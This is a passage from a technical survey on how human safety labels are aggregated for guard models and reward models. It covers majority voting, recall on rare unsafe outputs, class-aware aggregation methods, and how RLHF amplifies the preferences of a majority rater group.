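The numerator on the left is the error that the vote removes, and the denominator reflects the data that the separate labels add. Separate labels do better when the vote removes little error relative to the benefit of the extra data. The right side shrinks as the dataset grows, so voting is more likely to do better on large datasets, where a model needs extra labels less. With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the right side is 0.039. If raters are wrong 20% of the time, a vote of three removes 0.096, so voting does better. If they are wrong 45% of the time, it removes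 only 0.025.

However, the inequality doesn't support the advice about small panels. By the paper's formula, η is 1 for any panel of fewer than 27 raters, regardless of δ. The denominator is then zero and the inequality can't hold, so voting has the lower upper limit on loss. The method with the lower limit can still have the higher loss, so the case for separate labels with few raters has to come from experiments.

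The experiments partly support the prediction. With simulated errors on tasks with six and ten classes, separate labels consistently gave higher accuracy. On two binary tasks, which are closer to safety labelling, majority labels tended to do better. Wei and colleagues suggest that voting removes more noise when there are only two answers. One of these tasks, German, shows the predicted reversal when raters are wrong 40% of the time. Separate labels led by 68.3% to 65.8% with three raters, and majority labels led by 71.8% to 64.8% with 25. But always guessing the more common class would score about 70% on that task, so neither lead is impressive.

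Experiments with labels from real people also favour majority labels, if anything. On CIFAR-10N, which has three labels per image, about 18% of them wrong, separate labels gave 89.8% accuracy with the usual loss and majority labels gave 89.5%. Wei and colleagues count this dataset as favouring separate labels, but their significance test gives *p* = 0.71, so the difference could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10H, where about 7 to 9% of labels are wrong, majority labels gave significantly higher accuracy. With 49 labels per image, they reached 81.7%, compared with 80.8% for separate labels.

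Older simulations support the advice about unreliable raters. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) compared the two methods on 12 binary tasks with five labels per item. Keeping all the labels was at least as good as majority voting, and usually better, when each label was right 60% of the time, but it had no advantage when labels were right 80% of the time. *Majority Voting and Pairing with Multiple Noisy Labeling* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that majority voting works well when the votes are fairly certain, and that keeping both the majority and minority labels works better when they aren't.

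These findings can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' result that the advantage of separate labels shrinks on noisier problems, because the two papers compare different quantities. Cheng and colleagues compare how precisely each method locates the boundary when there are very many outputs. In their analysis, a noisy problem is one where raters split almost evenly on many outputs, and a majority vote keeps most of the information from those outputs. Wei and colleagues compare limits on the loss with a finite dataset, and their noisy problem is one where raters often err even on easy items. A vote among a few raters removes few of these errors, so developers lose little by skipping it.

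Wei and colleagues' comparison also counts every wrong label against the separate-labels method. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, random errors that leave most raters correct don't count against it, because they don't move the decision boundary. The gap between the methods narrows on very noisy data in both papers, but separate labels start ahead in Cheng and colleagues' paper, while the majority vote starts ahead in Wei and colleagues'.

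### Ways to deliver the votes during training

A developer who keeps all the votes still has to choose how to present them to the model. Soft labels and separate labels have the same ideal prediction, but a real training run may not reach it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared three ways of presenting the votes on CIFAR-10H. Each showed the model every image once per epoch (one pass through the training data).

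The reply about household cleaners received three votes for "unsafe" and two for "safe". Soft labels would give the model a target of 0.6 for "unsafe" in every epoch. Repeated hard labels would use one of the actual votes in each epoch, so over five epochs the model would train on "unsafe" three times and "safe" twice. Sampled labels would be drawn at random in each epoch, with a 0.6 probability of "unsafe". None of these methods gives an item more influence for having more raters, whereas adding a separate copy of the item for each vote would.

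Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained the same small image network with each method and measured its loss (lower is better) against all the human votes on held-out images.

| Votes used per image | Soft labels | Sampled labels | Repeated hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| All original votes | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

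Hard labels did better in every row, but the evidence is weak. With only five runs per setting, no single result for 5 to 50 votes remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the effect. With all the original votes, sampled and soft labels did not differ significantly.

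A changing label might help when there are few votes because it stops the network from fitting an imprecise vote fraction too closely. The gains were somewhat larger on images where the few votes poorly matched the full set of votes, though that correlation was weak. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* found that language models, by contrast, predicted better when trained on proportions than on repeated individual answers, so developers have no general reason to prefer either method.

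How often the label is resampled matters more. The loss was 0.503 when the researchers sampled a new label every epoch and 0.669 when they kept each sampled label for 50 epochs. A developer who samples one vote per output when building the dataset and never resamples loses much of the benefit of having several votes.

Majority labels did much worse than any of these methods on the same measure, with a loss of 0.728. They also gave slightly lower accuracy than soft labels, 85.7% compared with 86.9%, although Wei and colleagues found that majority labels were slightly more accurate on images from the same dataset. The choice of labels evidently affects accuracy so little that the details of training can reverse the result, but it has a large effect on the model's probabilities, as the theory predicts.

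### More raters or more outputs?

A developer can spend the next label on an output that already has one or on a new output. The rates above give a first answer. Let *c* be the cost of obtaining an output, measured in labels, so that *n* outputs with *m* labels each cost *n*(*c* + *m*). For a fixed budget, the variance of the learned direction is then proportional to

- 1 + c/m with every label, if the noise model is right
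- (c + m)/√m with majority labels

If outputs are free, *c* is 0 and the first expression doesn't depend on *m*, so one rater on each of 1,000 outputs is as good as five raters on each of 200. The second expression becomes √m, so a developer who plans to train on majority labels should collect one label per output. If an output costs as much as three labels, the first expression falls from 4 with one rater to 1.6 with five and 1.3 with ten. The second is lowest when *m* = *c*, or three raters here.

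In 2008, Sheng and colleagues found a stronger case for repeated labels. They trained decision trees on data with simulated errors and treated new items as free. On one task, classifying mushrooms, adding labels to the same 100 items raised accuracy more than labelling new ones when labels were right 60% of the time. Labelling new items worked better when labels were right 80% of the time and there were 50 items to start from, because a few labels per item had already removed most of the errors.

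Unlike Cheng and colleagues' raters, theirs are wrong as often on the easiest items as on the hardest. That makes majority voting much more useful, especially for a decision tree, which can fit individual wrong labels. When an item cost as much as three labels and labels were right 60% of the time, collecting five labels per item beat collecting one on 11 of the 12 tasks and tied on the other.

Sheng and colleagues got higher accuracy from the same number of labels by choosing which items to label again. Picking the items with the most divided votes worked badly because it used most of the labels on a few items and never relabeled items where three raters had agreed on a wrong answer. Their better rule estimates the probability that the current majority is wrong, which is about 31% after a two-to-one vote and 6% after three votes to none. They combined this estimate with the uncertainty of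 a model trained on the data so far. This raised average accuracy over the 12 tasks to 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when labels were spread evenly.

In those simulations, every item had a correct answer that most raters would eventually give, so more votes always settled the label. If raters are evenly split over a reply because their values differ, more votes won't settle it, and a rule like this could keep adding labels to it.

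Recent studies mostly favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to predict how a panel would vote. In a simulation with fixed budgets, spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 cases, significantly in 14. Additional labels on the same item also helped, but with quickly diminishing returns. On IEMOCAP, one of the three collections, the first additional label reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the next by 0.22.

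The number of raters a developer needs also depends on what the model should learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on pairs of sentences with soft labels made from 3 to 100 votes per item. With three votes, the models got 81% of the improvement that 100 votes gave in matching the proportion of raters who chose each label. They got only 51% of the improvement in identifying which items divide people, and needed about 20 votes to reach 89%. A smaller test on DICES conversations showed a similar difference. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, however, so these figures don't show whether labeling new items would have helped more than adding votes.

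Test sets need separate treatment because their purpose is to compare finished models reliably. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once ranks systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that larger panels are better once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. For one measure on DICES, accounting for those habits raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100. An unusually strict rater affects the results for every conversation they judge, and giving the same small panel more conversations doesn't average that out.

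### Raters with different boundaries

Cheng and colleagues assume the same θ for every rater, so their raters can differ in reliability but would all draw the boundary in the same place if they made no mistakes. Wei and colleagues assume that each item has a correct label. Neither assumption fits raters who disagree because of their values.

Suppose 60% of raters would flag every reply like the BeaverTails one that lists sexual positions, and 40% would flag none. In Cheng and colleagues' model, an unsafe share of 0.6 means the reply is close to the boundary, so a slightly more explicit version should bring raters closer to agreement, but with these raters it would change nobody's label.

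When 60% of a large panel agree on a label, a model trained on majority labels learns the boundary that the 60% use, while a model trained on every label learns the proportion, 0.6. Adding raters makes each model a more precise estimate of its own target, but because the targets differ, comparing the variances can't show which model is better.

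## What happens to the vote when unsafe outputs are rare?

If only 5% of outputs are unsafe, a rater who labels everything safe is right 95% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well raters find unsafe outputs, and a majority vote can miss most of them even as its accuracy improves. To see how, we again assume that every output has a correct label.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to safe and unsafe outputs separately. Adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to catch unsafe outputs only if each rater catches more than half of them, however good the raters are at passing safe ones.

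### Recall falls while accuracy rises

Suppose a developer has 100,000 outputs, of which 5,000 are unsafe. Each rater catches 40% of the unsafe outputs and passes 95% of the safe ones, and raters err independently. With five raters, an unsafe output gets the majority label "unsafe" if at least three of them flag it, which has probability

10 · 0.4³ · 0.6² + 5 · 0.4⁴ · 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317

The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

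| Raters per output | Recall | Accuracy | Unsafe outputs labelled unsafe | Safe outputs labelled unsafe | Share of outputs labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.923 | 2,000 | 4,750 | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.961 | 1,760 | 689 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.965 | 1,587 | 110 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.958 | 769 | 0 | 0.8% |

Going from one rater to five removes 4,640 false alarms and only 413 correct flags, so accuracy rises. This helps a developer who only needs clean examples of unsafe text, because 94% of the flagged outputs are unsafe, up from 30%. But 3,413 unsafe outputs enter the training set labelled "safe".

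Accuracy is highest with five raters. With more raters, it slowly falls towards 95%, the accuracy of labelling every output safe. A panel of twenty-five is still more accurate than a single rater, although it misses 85% of the unsafe outputs.

### When a vote recovers every class

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, prove a version of Condorcet's theorem for classes of unequal size. For a given class, let *g* be the fraction of raters who are right on it with probability above ½ + δ. Let *b* be the fraction who are right at most half the time, but at least a fraction *U* of the time. If raters err independently given the correct label, the majority vote's error rate approaches zero as the panel grows, provided that for every class

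g · (1 + 2δ) + 2 · b · U > 1

Dividing by two shows that this guarantees an average accuracy above one half on that class. Some raters can do worse than chance if others do well enough to compensate. For example, if 60% of the raters on a large panel each caught just over 70% of the unsafe outputs and the rest caught 30%, the average would be about 54%, and the majority vote would recover the unsafe outputs.

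Each class's share of the majority labels can't differ from its true share by more than the vote's overall error rate, so it approaches the true share as that rate goes to zero.

In the worked example, the condition holds for safe outputs, where the left side is close to 1.9. It fails for unsafe outputs, where no rater is right more than half the time. For these outputs, *g* is 0, *b* is 1 and *U* is 0.4, so the left side is 0.8. The corollary therefore doesn't apply, and in the table the share of outputs labelled unsafe falls well below 5%.

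A developer can't rely on the class share alone to check the labels. The single rater's 6.8% is closer to the true 5% than the share from any of the votes, yet 70% of that rater's flags are wrong.

The condition doesn't depend on how rare unsafe outputs are. If each rater caught 60% of unsafe outputs, the majority vote of a large enough panel of independent raters would catch nearly all of them, even if only one output in a thousand were unsafe. In this theory, the vote fails because raters' sensitivity is low. When unsafe outputs are rare, accuracy can stay high even if the vote misses most of them.

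### People miss more when there is less to find

People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and votes of three, five and seven students missed more. When at least a quarter were cancerous, voting reduced the misses.

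The students knew the proportions in advance. One person working alone can reasonably call a doubtful cell healthy when nine in ten are healthy. But if every voter does this, the vote counts the low base rate of unhealthy cells several times.

The researchers also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. When one in five of the known images also showed a cancerous cell and people answered yes or no, votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. A neural network trained on the crowd's labels missed 24% on new images, so most of the crowd's error carried over to the network.

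Making half of the feedback images cancerous reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. Asking people for a probability also helped, and correcting the crowd's average probability *p* helped most. The correction is

ln( f(p) / (1 − f(p)) ) = α · ln( p / (1 − p) ) + β

where Epping and colleagues fitted α and β to the images with known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, for instance, a crowd average of 0.36 becomes about 0.75. The corrected labels missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy ones. Correcting each person's answers without correcting the average made things worse, raising individual misses to 58%.

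These are medical images, and Epping and colleagues warn that the effect may differ in content moderation. A language model that judges each output in a separate prompt isn't shown how rare unsafe outputs are, so their rarity shouldn't make it more lenient, though it may still miss a large share of them.

To measure sensitivity on safety data, researchers need a reference they trust more than the raters. DICES allows a rough comparison because it also has expert labels. In 30% of all its conversations, the experts flagged the conversation as unsafe but the crowd's majority label passed it. The crowd would have caught only 69% of what the experts flagged even if every conversation on which the two agreed had been unsafe, so its actual sensitivity against the experts was probably much lower. But unsafe conversations weren't rare in this dataset, and the experts may have applied a stricter standard.

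### Lowering the number of flags required

A developer who has each rater's label can replace the majority vote with a quorum rule, which marks an output unsafe when at least *k* of its *m* raters flag it. In the worked example with twenty-five raters, an unsafe output gets ten flags on average and a safe one gets 1.25. A majority vote requires thirteen. Requiring six would catch 97% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly mark 0.1% of the safe ones as unsafe, so the individual votes contain information that the majority label discards.

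The right cutoff is hard to find without knowing the correct labels. *Imbalanced Multiple Noisy Labeling for Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Sheng, 2013) proposes an algorithm for finding it, called PLAT ("Positive LAbel frequency Threshold").

1. For each item, it takes the fraction of raters who gave the positive label, which here means "unsafe".
2. It adjusts the cutoff to suit the dataset, without information about the raters' quality or the true share of each class.
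3. It labels items above the cutoff positive and the others negative.

When raters are equally good on both classes, PLAT gives nearly the same results as a majority vote. Zhang, Wu and Sheng also tested PLAT on eight datasets labelled by Mechanical Turk workers (*Imbalanced Multiple Noisy Labeling*, 2015), and it did better than the other methods they tried. In *Active Learning With Imbalanced Multiple Noisy Labeling* (2015), they used it in a system that chooses which items to label next.

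With a small panel, no cutoff works well. In the worked example, lowering the cutoff to two flags out of five raises recall from 32% to 66%, but it also raises false alarms from 110 to 2,146. An output with exactly two flags has a 46% chance of being unsafe, so the majority rule is the most accurate cutoff for five raters. A developer who wants higher recall has to accept lower accuracy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

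*Consensus algorithms for biased labeling in crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2017) examined eight real datasets and found that many raters were significantly better on the common class than on the rare one. Four established methods, including Dawid-Skene and GLAD, did badly on these data. This is unsurprising for GLAD, which assumes that a rater is equally good on both classes. Dawid-Skene allows for a difference, but it may have done badly because a rare class leaves too few items from which to estimate raters' sensitivity.

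Their alternative, adaptive weighted majority voting, uses the frequency of positive labels to estimate how biased the raters are, then gives positive and negative labels different weights. If each flag has weight w₁ and each "safe" label has weight w₀, an output with *k* flags from *m* raters is unsafe when

k · w₁ > (m − k) · w₀

or, equivalently, when k/m is above w₀ / (w₀ + w₁). Weights of 3 and 1 put the cutoff at 0.25, so two flags out of five are enough. If the weights are the same for every output, the method is another way to choose a cutoff. It had the best overall performance of the five methods in the study.

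A developer trying to save money might do the opposite and require more agreement. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2014), Jamison and Gurevych calculated that if 1% of items belong to the rare class, five labels per item at 3.3 cents each come to $16.50 for every rare item. They recommend dropping an item as soon as one rater gives it the common label, which cut the cost by about 70% on tasks such as deciding whether two emails belong to the same thread. In the worked example, this rule would discard 99% of unsafe outputs, because all five raters flag an unsafe output only 1% of the time.

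### A model with separate abilities for each class

One cutoff for the whole dataset treats all raters alike and all outputs as equally hard. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues' model, CC-Rasch, gives each rater an ability on each class, and each item a difficulty for each class it might belong to. The probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

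The rater in the worked example has an ability of about 2.9 on safe outputs and −0.4 on unsafe ones, so at difficulty 0 they label 95% of safe outputs and 40% of unsafe outputs correctly. Unlike GLAD, the model can represent outputs that competent raters usually get wrong, because an output's difficulty can exceed a good rater's ability. It estimates the labels, abilities and difficulties together by expectation-maximisation, the method Dawid-Skene uses.

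Singer and colleagues tested it on 33 datasets, 22 of them with two classes, according to their detailed results, although one passage gives the total as 27 and a set of bird photographs appears twice. The table averages the results for the eight two-class datasets in which the common class is at least three times the size of the rare one. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the two classes, and macro F1 is their average F1 score.

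| Method | Recall on the rare class | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| GLAD | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| PLAT | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

CC-Rasch found more of the rare items than the majority vote did, but it also produced many more false alarms. On a product-classification dataset with three labels per item, which is typical of safety data, it raised recall from 0.61 to 0.83 and lowered macro F1 from 0.77 to 0.71. Given the class sizes, these scores imply that the share of rare-class labels that were correct fell from about 57% to 39%. The loss is smaller with Dawid-Skene, which has the highest balanced accuracy of the five methods on these eight datasets.

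Some of the gains are also based on very few items. For the most imbalanced datasets with more than two classes, the paper reports that CC-Rasch improved recall by 7.4 points over Dawid-Skene. All of that gain comes from one dataset, where recall rose from 0.44 to 0.67, apparently because CC-Rasch found six of nine rare items instead of four. In the only dataset where the rare class makes up 5% of items, as in the worked example, CC-Rasch had the same recall as the majority vote and a lower macro F1.

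The benchmark includes a set of online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, with about 20 toxicity labels per comment. The majority vote already had a recall of 0.92 on this set. Dawid-Skene raised it to 0.97 and slightly improved macro F1, while CC-Rasch reached 0.96 but lowered macro F1 from 0.98 to 0.92. PLAT found every rare item, but its macro F1 was only 0.74. Raters seem to recognise most openly toxic comments, at least as judged by the dataset's own reference labels, so a special method for rare classes adds little for this kind of harm.

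A simulation shows more clearly when CC-Rasch should help. Singer and colleagues made a quarter of the raters good on both classes and a quarter bad on both. The rest specialised in either the common class or the rare one. As they replaced rare-class specialists with common-class specialists, the standard methods found fewer rare items, while CC-Rasch's recall was more stable. A safety team could be in this position if only a few of its raters recognise coded insults or dangerous medical advice.

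### What the guard model learns from the vote

In the worked example, the five-rater labels give a guard model 1,697 "unsafe" training examples instead of 5,000. If the model is calibrated to those labels, its predictions average 1.7%. An operator who takes that as the rate of unsafe outputs underestimates it by a factor of three.

The examples that remain are also unrepresentative, because some unsafe outputs are much easier to catch than others. Suppose 1,250 of the 5,000 are obvious, such as bomb recipes, and each rater catches 94% of them. The other 3,750 are subtle, such as a painkiller dose that would harm a small child, and each rater catches 22%. Average sensitivity is still 40%. The table shows the probability of "unsafe" that an ideal model would learn for each kind of output.

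| Output | From separate labels | From the majority of 5 | From the majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously unsafe | 0.94 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |
| Subtly unsafe | 0.22 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

With twenty-five raters, the majority label is "unsafe" for nearly all of the obvious outputs but only about four of the 3,750 subtle ones, so the model trains on thousands of subtle harms labeled "safe". A model trained on the majority of five still scores subtle harms higher than safe outputs, and a threshold of about 0.02 would separate them. Giving each "unsafe" label twenty times the weight in training would also work, because it raises the score for subtle harms from 0.074 to 0.62. But both fixes depend on the model learning small probabilities precisely. If the model trains on each rater's label separately, it has to learn the gap between 0.22 for subtle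 harms and 0.05 for safe outputs, which is much easier.

The skew can also grow if the developer uses the trained model to label more data. *Learning from Crowds with Sparse and Imbalanced Annotations* (2021) describes this for self-training, in which a model repeatedly adds its most confident predictions to its own training set. A model that starts with skewed labels is most confident about the common classes, so it adds more of those and leaves out the rare ones. The paper proposes considering the class distribution when choosing which predictions to add.

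A test set labelled by the same kind of vote won't reveal any of this, because the missed harms are labelled safe there too. A perfect guard model would flag all 5,000 unsafe outputs in the worked example and nothing else. Measured against the majority labels of five raters, 68% of its flags would count as false alarms, and its F1 would be 0.47.

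## What happens when one group supplies most of the labels?

Raters can be careful and consistent and still apply different standards. Suppose 80% of a dataset's labels come from people who accept frank answers about dangerous chemicals, and 20% from people who don't. Neither group is making mistakes, so taking a majority vote doesn't correct any errors. At a threshold of 0.5, a guard model's decisions will match the larger group's standard whether it trains on the majority labels or on each rater's individual label.

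A reward model's behaviour is harder to predict, because it ranks many outputs and the groups may disagree about only some of them. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves two theorems about a single reward model fitted to comparisons from a mixed crowd. If all raters rank safe outputs above unsafe ones, the model does too. If the raters' rankings conflict, a group that supplies enough of the data determines the model's entire ranking.

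### What every group agrees on

In Lin and Brown's setup, raters compare trajectories, which are sequences of L situations and actions, such as a simulated robot's run across a room. A rater's reward for each step has two parts. The personal part depends on what the rater wants the robot to do, such as move quickly or stand still. The shared part is a penalty K for any unsafe step. Raters tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward.

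Let R be the largest personal reward, positive or negative, that any rater gives a single step. The first theorem states that if

K > 2 · L · R

then a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. The personal totals of two trajectories can differ by at most 2·L·R, when one earns +R at every step and the other −R. A single unsafe step costs more than that, so every rater prefers the safe trajectory, and the model follows a unanimous preference.

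This holds however unequal the groups are, but it assumes that all raters agree about which steps are unsafe. People probably do agree about bomb recipes, but raters disagreed about the lynching-tree conversation in DICES. When raters disagree about whether an output is safe, that judgment belongs to the personal part of the reward, and the first theorem gives no protection.

### Reward models and Borda count

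Lin and Brown use a result from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) to find out what a reward model does with conflicting preferences. If a developer collects unlimited comparisons, covers all pairs of outputs equally often, and trains with the usual loss, the reward model ranks the outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

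When training has minimised the loss, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with an output's score, so an output that won more often has a higher score.

Borda count can give a different winner from a majority vote on each pair. Suppose a developer collects three replies to the question about household cleaners, and one group supplies 60% of the comparisons while a stricter group supplies 40%.

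| Reply | Larger group's ranking | Smaller group's ranking | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the products and the gas | 1st | 3rd | 0.6 |
| Warns against mixing cleaners, without details | 2nd | 1st | 0.7 |
| Refuses to answer | 3rd | 2nd | 0.2 |

The detailed reply beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, so it wins under pairwise majority. But the general warning gets the highest reward because it wins 40% of its comparisons with the detailed reply and all of those with the refusal.

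The smaller group gets its favourite here, but only because the developer included a refusal among the replies. Without it, the detailed reply wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The choice of replies can therefore decide which group gets its favourite. Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the larger group pretended to like the general warning least, that reply's average would fall to 0.4 and the detailed reply would win.

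Borda count also doesn't account for how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but a reply that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons with replies that don't.

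More anonymous comparisons wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from them, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for as few as two outputs and two types of user. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), the developer would need several comparisons from the same person, since someone with a slight preference might choose the same reply six times out of ten, while someone who cares a great deal would choose it nearly every time.

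It isn't obvious that a developer should want the ranking by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The two rankings also agree if raters differ only by the same kind of random noise on every output.

### When one group's ranking takes over

Lin and Brown's second theorem gives a share of the data that is large enough for one group to determine the whole ranking. Let *p* be the group's share of the comparisons and *n* the number of trajectories. For every pair whose order is in dispute between groups, count the trajectories that this group ranks strictly between the two, and let N be the smallest such count. If

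p > (n − 1) / (N + n)

then the reward model orders every pair as the group does.

The proof compares wins when the group prefers trajectory A to trajectory B. The group's raters give A at least N + 1 more wins than B, and the other raters can give B at most *n* − 1 more wins than A. The group therefore prevails if *p*(N + 1) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*n* − 1), which rearranges to the formula above.

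With a single pair, *n* is 2 and N is 0, so the threshold is one half, as in an ordinary vote. With ten trajectories and a disputed pair that is adjacent in the group's ranking, the threshold is 9/10. It would fall to 9/14, or 0.64, if at least four trajectories separated every disputed pair. For the three replies about cleaners, the threshold is 2/3, so the model doesn't adopt the ranking of a 60% group. At 70%, the detailed reply would score 0.7 and the general warning 0.65, and the model would adopt the larger group's ranking.

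The condition is sufficient, but a much smaller share is often enough. The 0.9 threshold covers the worst case, in which the group ranks A just above B while everyone else puts B first and A last. If two groups rank ten trajectories in opposite orders, the larger group determines the whole ranking with any share above one half. Lin and Brown also derive a tighter bound for rankings without ties, which gives one half in this case.

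Lin and Brown then trained reward models on data in which the larger group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. The raters were simulated, each with a known reward function. In one environment, the larger group wanted a robot to stand still, the smaller group wanted it to run, and both wanted it to avoid certain areas. In another, the larger group preferred running forwards to running backwards, and both groups wanted the robot to obey a speed limit. Both reward models scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, and trajectories that suited the larger group above those that suited the smaller one. This agrees with the theorems, but Lin and Brown tested only a ten-to-one split, so the results don't show what share of the comparisons a group must supply before its preferences prevail.

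The bias causes trouble when a developer reuses the reward model for a new task. The simplest approach trains the robot on a weighted sum of the task's own reward and the learned reward. In the unbalanced setting, the robot committed many safety violations when the learned reward had a low weight, and when the weight was high it stayed safe but did well only on tasks that suited the larger group.

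### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown address this problem by keeping the groups separate during training. A neural network uses each rater's comparisons to infer a code for that rater's preferences. A second network learns how to act for each code, which gives the robot a set of skills. For a new task, a controller trained only on that task's reward learns which skill to use at each moment. All groups wanted to avoid unsafe steps, so every skill and any combination of skills should be safe. The method requires comparisons to be grouped by rater, but it doesn't require the raters' identities.

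The table gives averages over six simulated environments. A task reward of 1 matches a method that knows the true safety rule, and a safety cost of 1 matches a robot trained on the task alone.

| Training method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and single reward model, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, two versions | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
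| Task reward and a reward model trained on safety comparisons only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Combining skills also held up better when one group dominated the data. Its average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02, while the weighted sum got worse by at least 0.1. However, the last row suggests a simpler solution for developers who can ask raters to compare outputs on safety alone, because this keeps the raters' other preferences out of the reward model.

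Lin and Brown also ran a small language test with one question, three categories of reply and two simulated users, who supplied 80% and 20% of the data. The method chose no harmful replies, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on the task alone. Both users agreed about which replies were harmful, so the test didn't cover disputes about safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some comparisons at random in the robot simulations, safety got worse, because the safety of the skills depends on the preferences used to train them.

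### How later training enlarges a small lead

A reward model that accurately records a 60-to-40 split can still produce a chatbot that almost always follows the 60%. Developers usually train the chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which looks for the distribution of replies π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the chatbot before this training, called the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose a fraction *p* of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the reward model has learned this correctly. The best solution then gives the two replies the odds

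π(A) / π(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the chatbot would choose A over B if the reference model were equally likely to write either.

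| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The exponent 1/β acts like a low sampling temperature, except that the developer builds it into the chatbot. An operator can raise the temperature later, but Slocum and colleagues found that this quickly makes the text worse, because it adjusts the probabilities of each token separately instead of the balance between whole replies.

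*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the smaller group's preference has virtually no effect on the chatbot's replies. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, a 51-to-49 split is enough to cause it. Giving the penalty a large weight, β, doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot then inherits the reference model's bias. If 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model writes B 99 times as often, the trained chatbot at β = 1 chooses A only 1.5% of the time. Collapse can therefore favour the smaller group too, if the reference model usually writes the reply that group prefers. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from two language models, the reference probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, possibly because the replies differed in length.

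Their alternative replaces the penalty with a term that rewards variety, −ln π(y). The best solution is then proportional to e^reward, which reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. They applied the term only to replies that were plausible under the reference model, since otherwise the chatbot could produce nonsense. This reduced the divergence between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's by about 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Because the gain is in agreement with the reward model, it doesn't help a group whose preferences the reward model already gets wrong.

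Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty into two settings, one for variety and one for closeness to the reference model. When the variety setting, α, is 1, the chatbot follows the raters' proportions, weighted by the reference model. But their models did best with α between 1 and the value equivalent to standard training. They suggest that giving the larger group's choice some extra weight helps when disagreement comes from random error, because it works like a majority vote.

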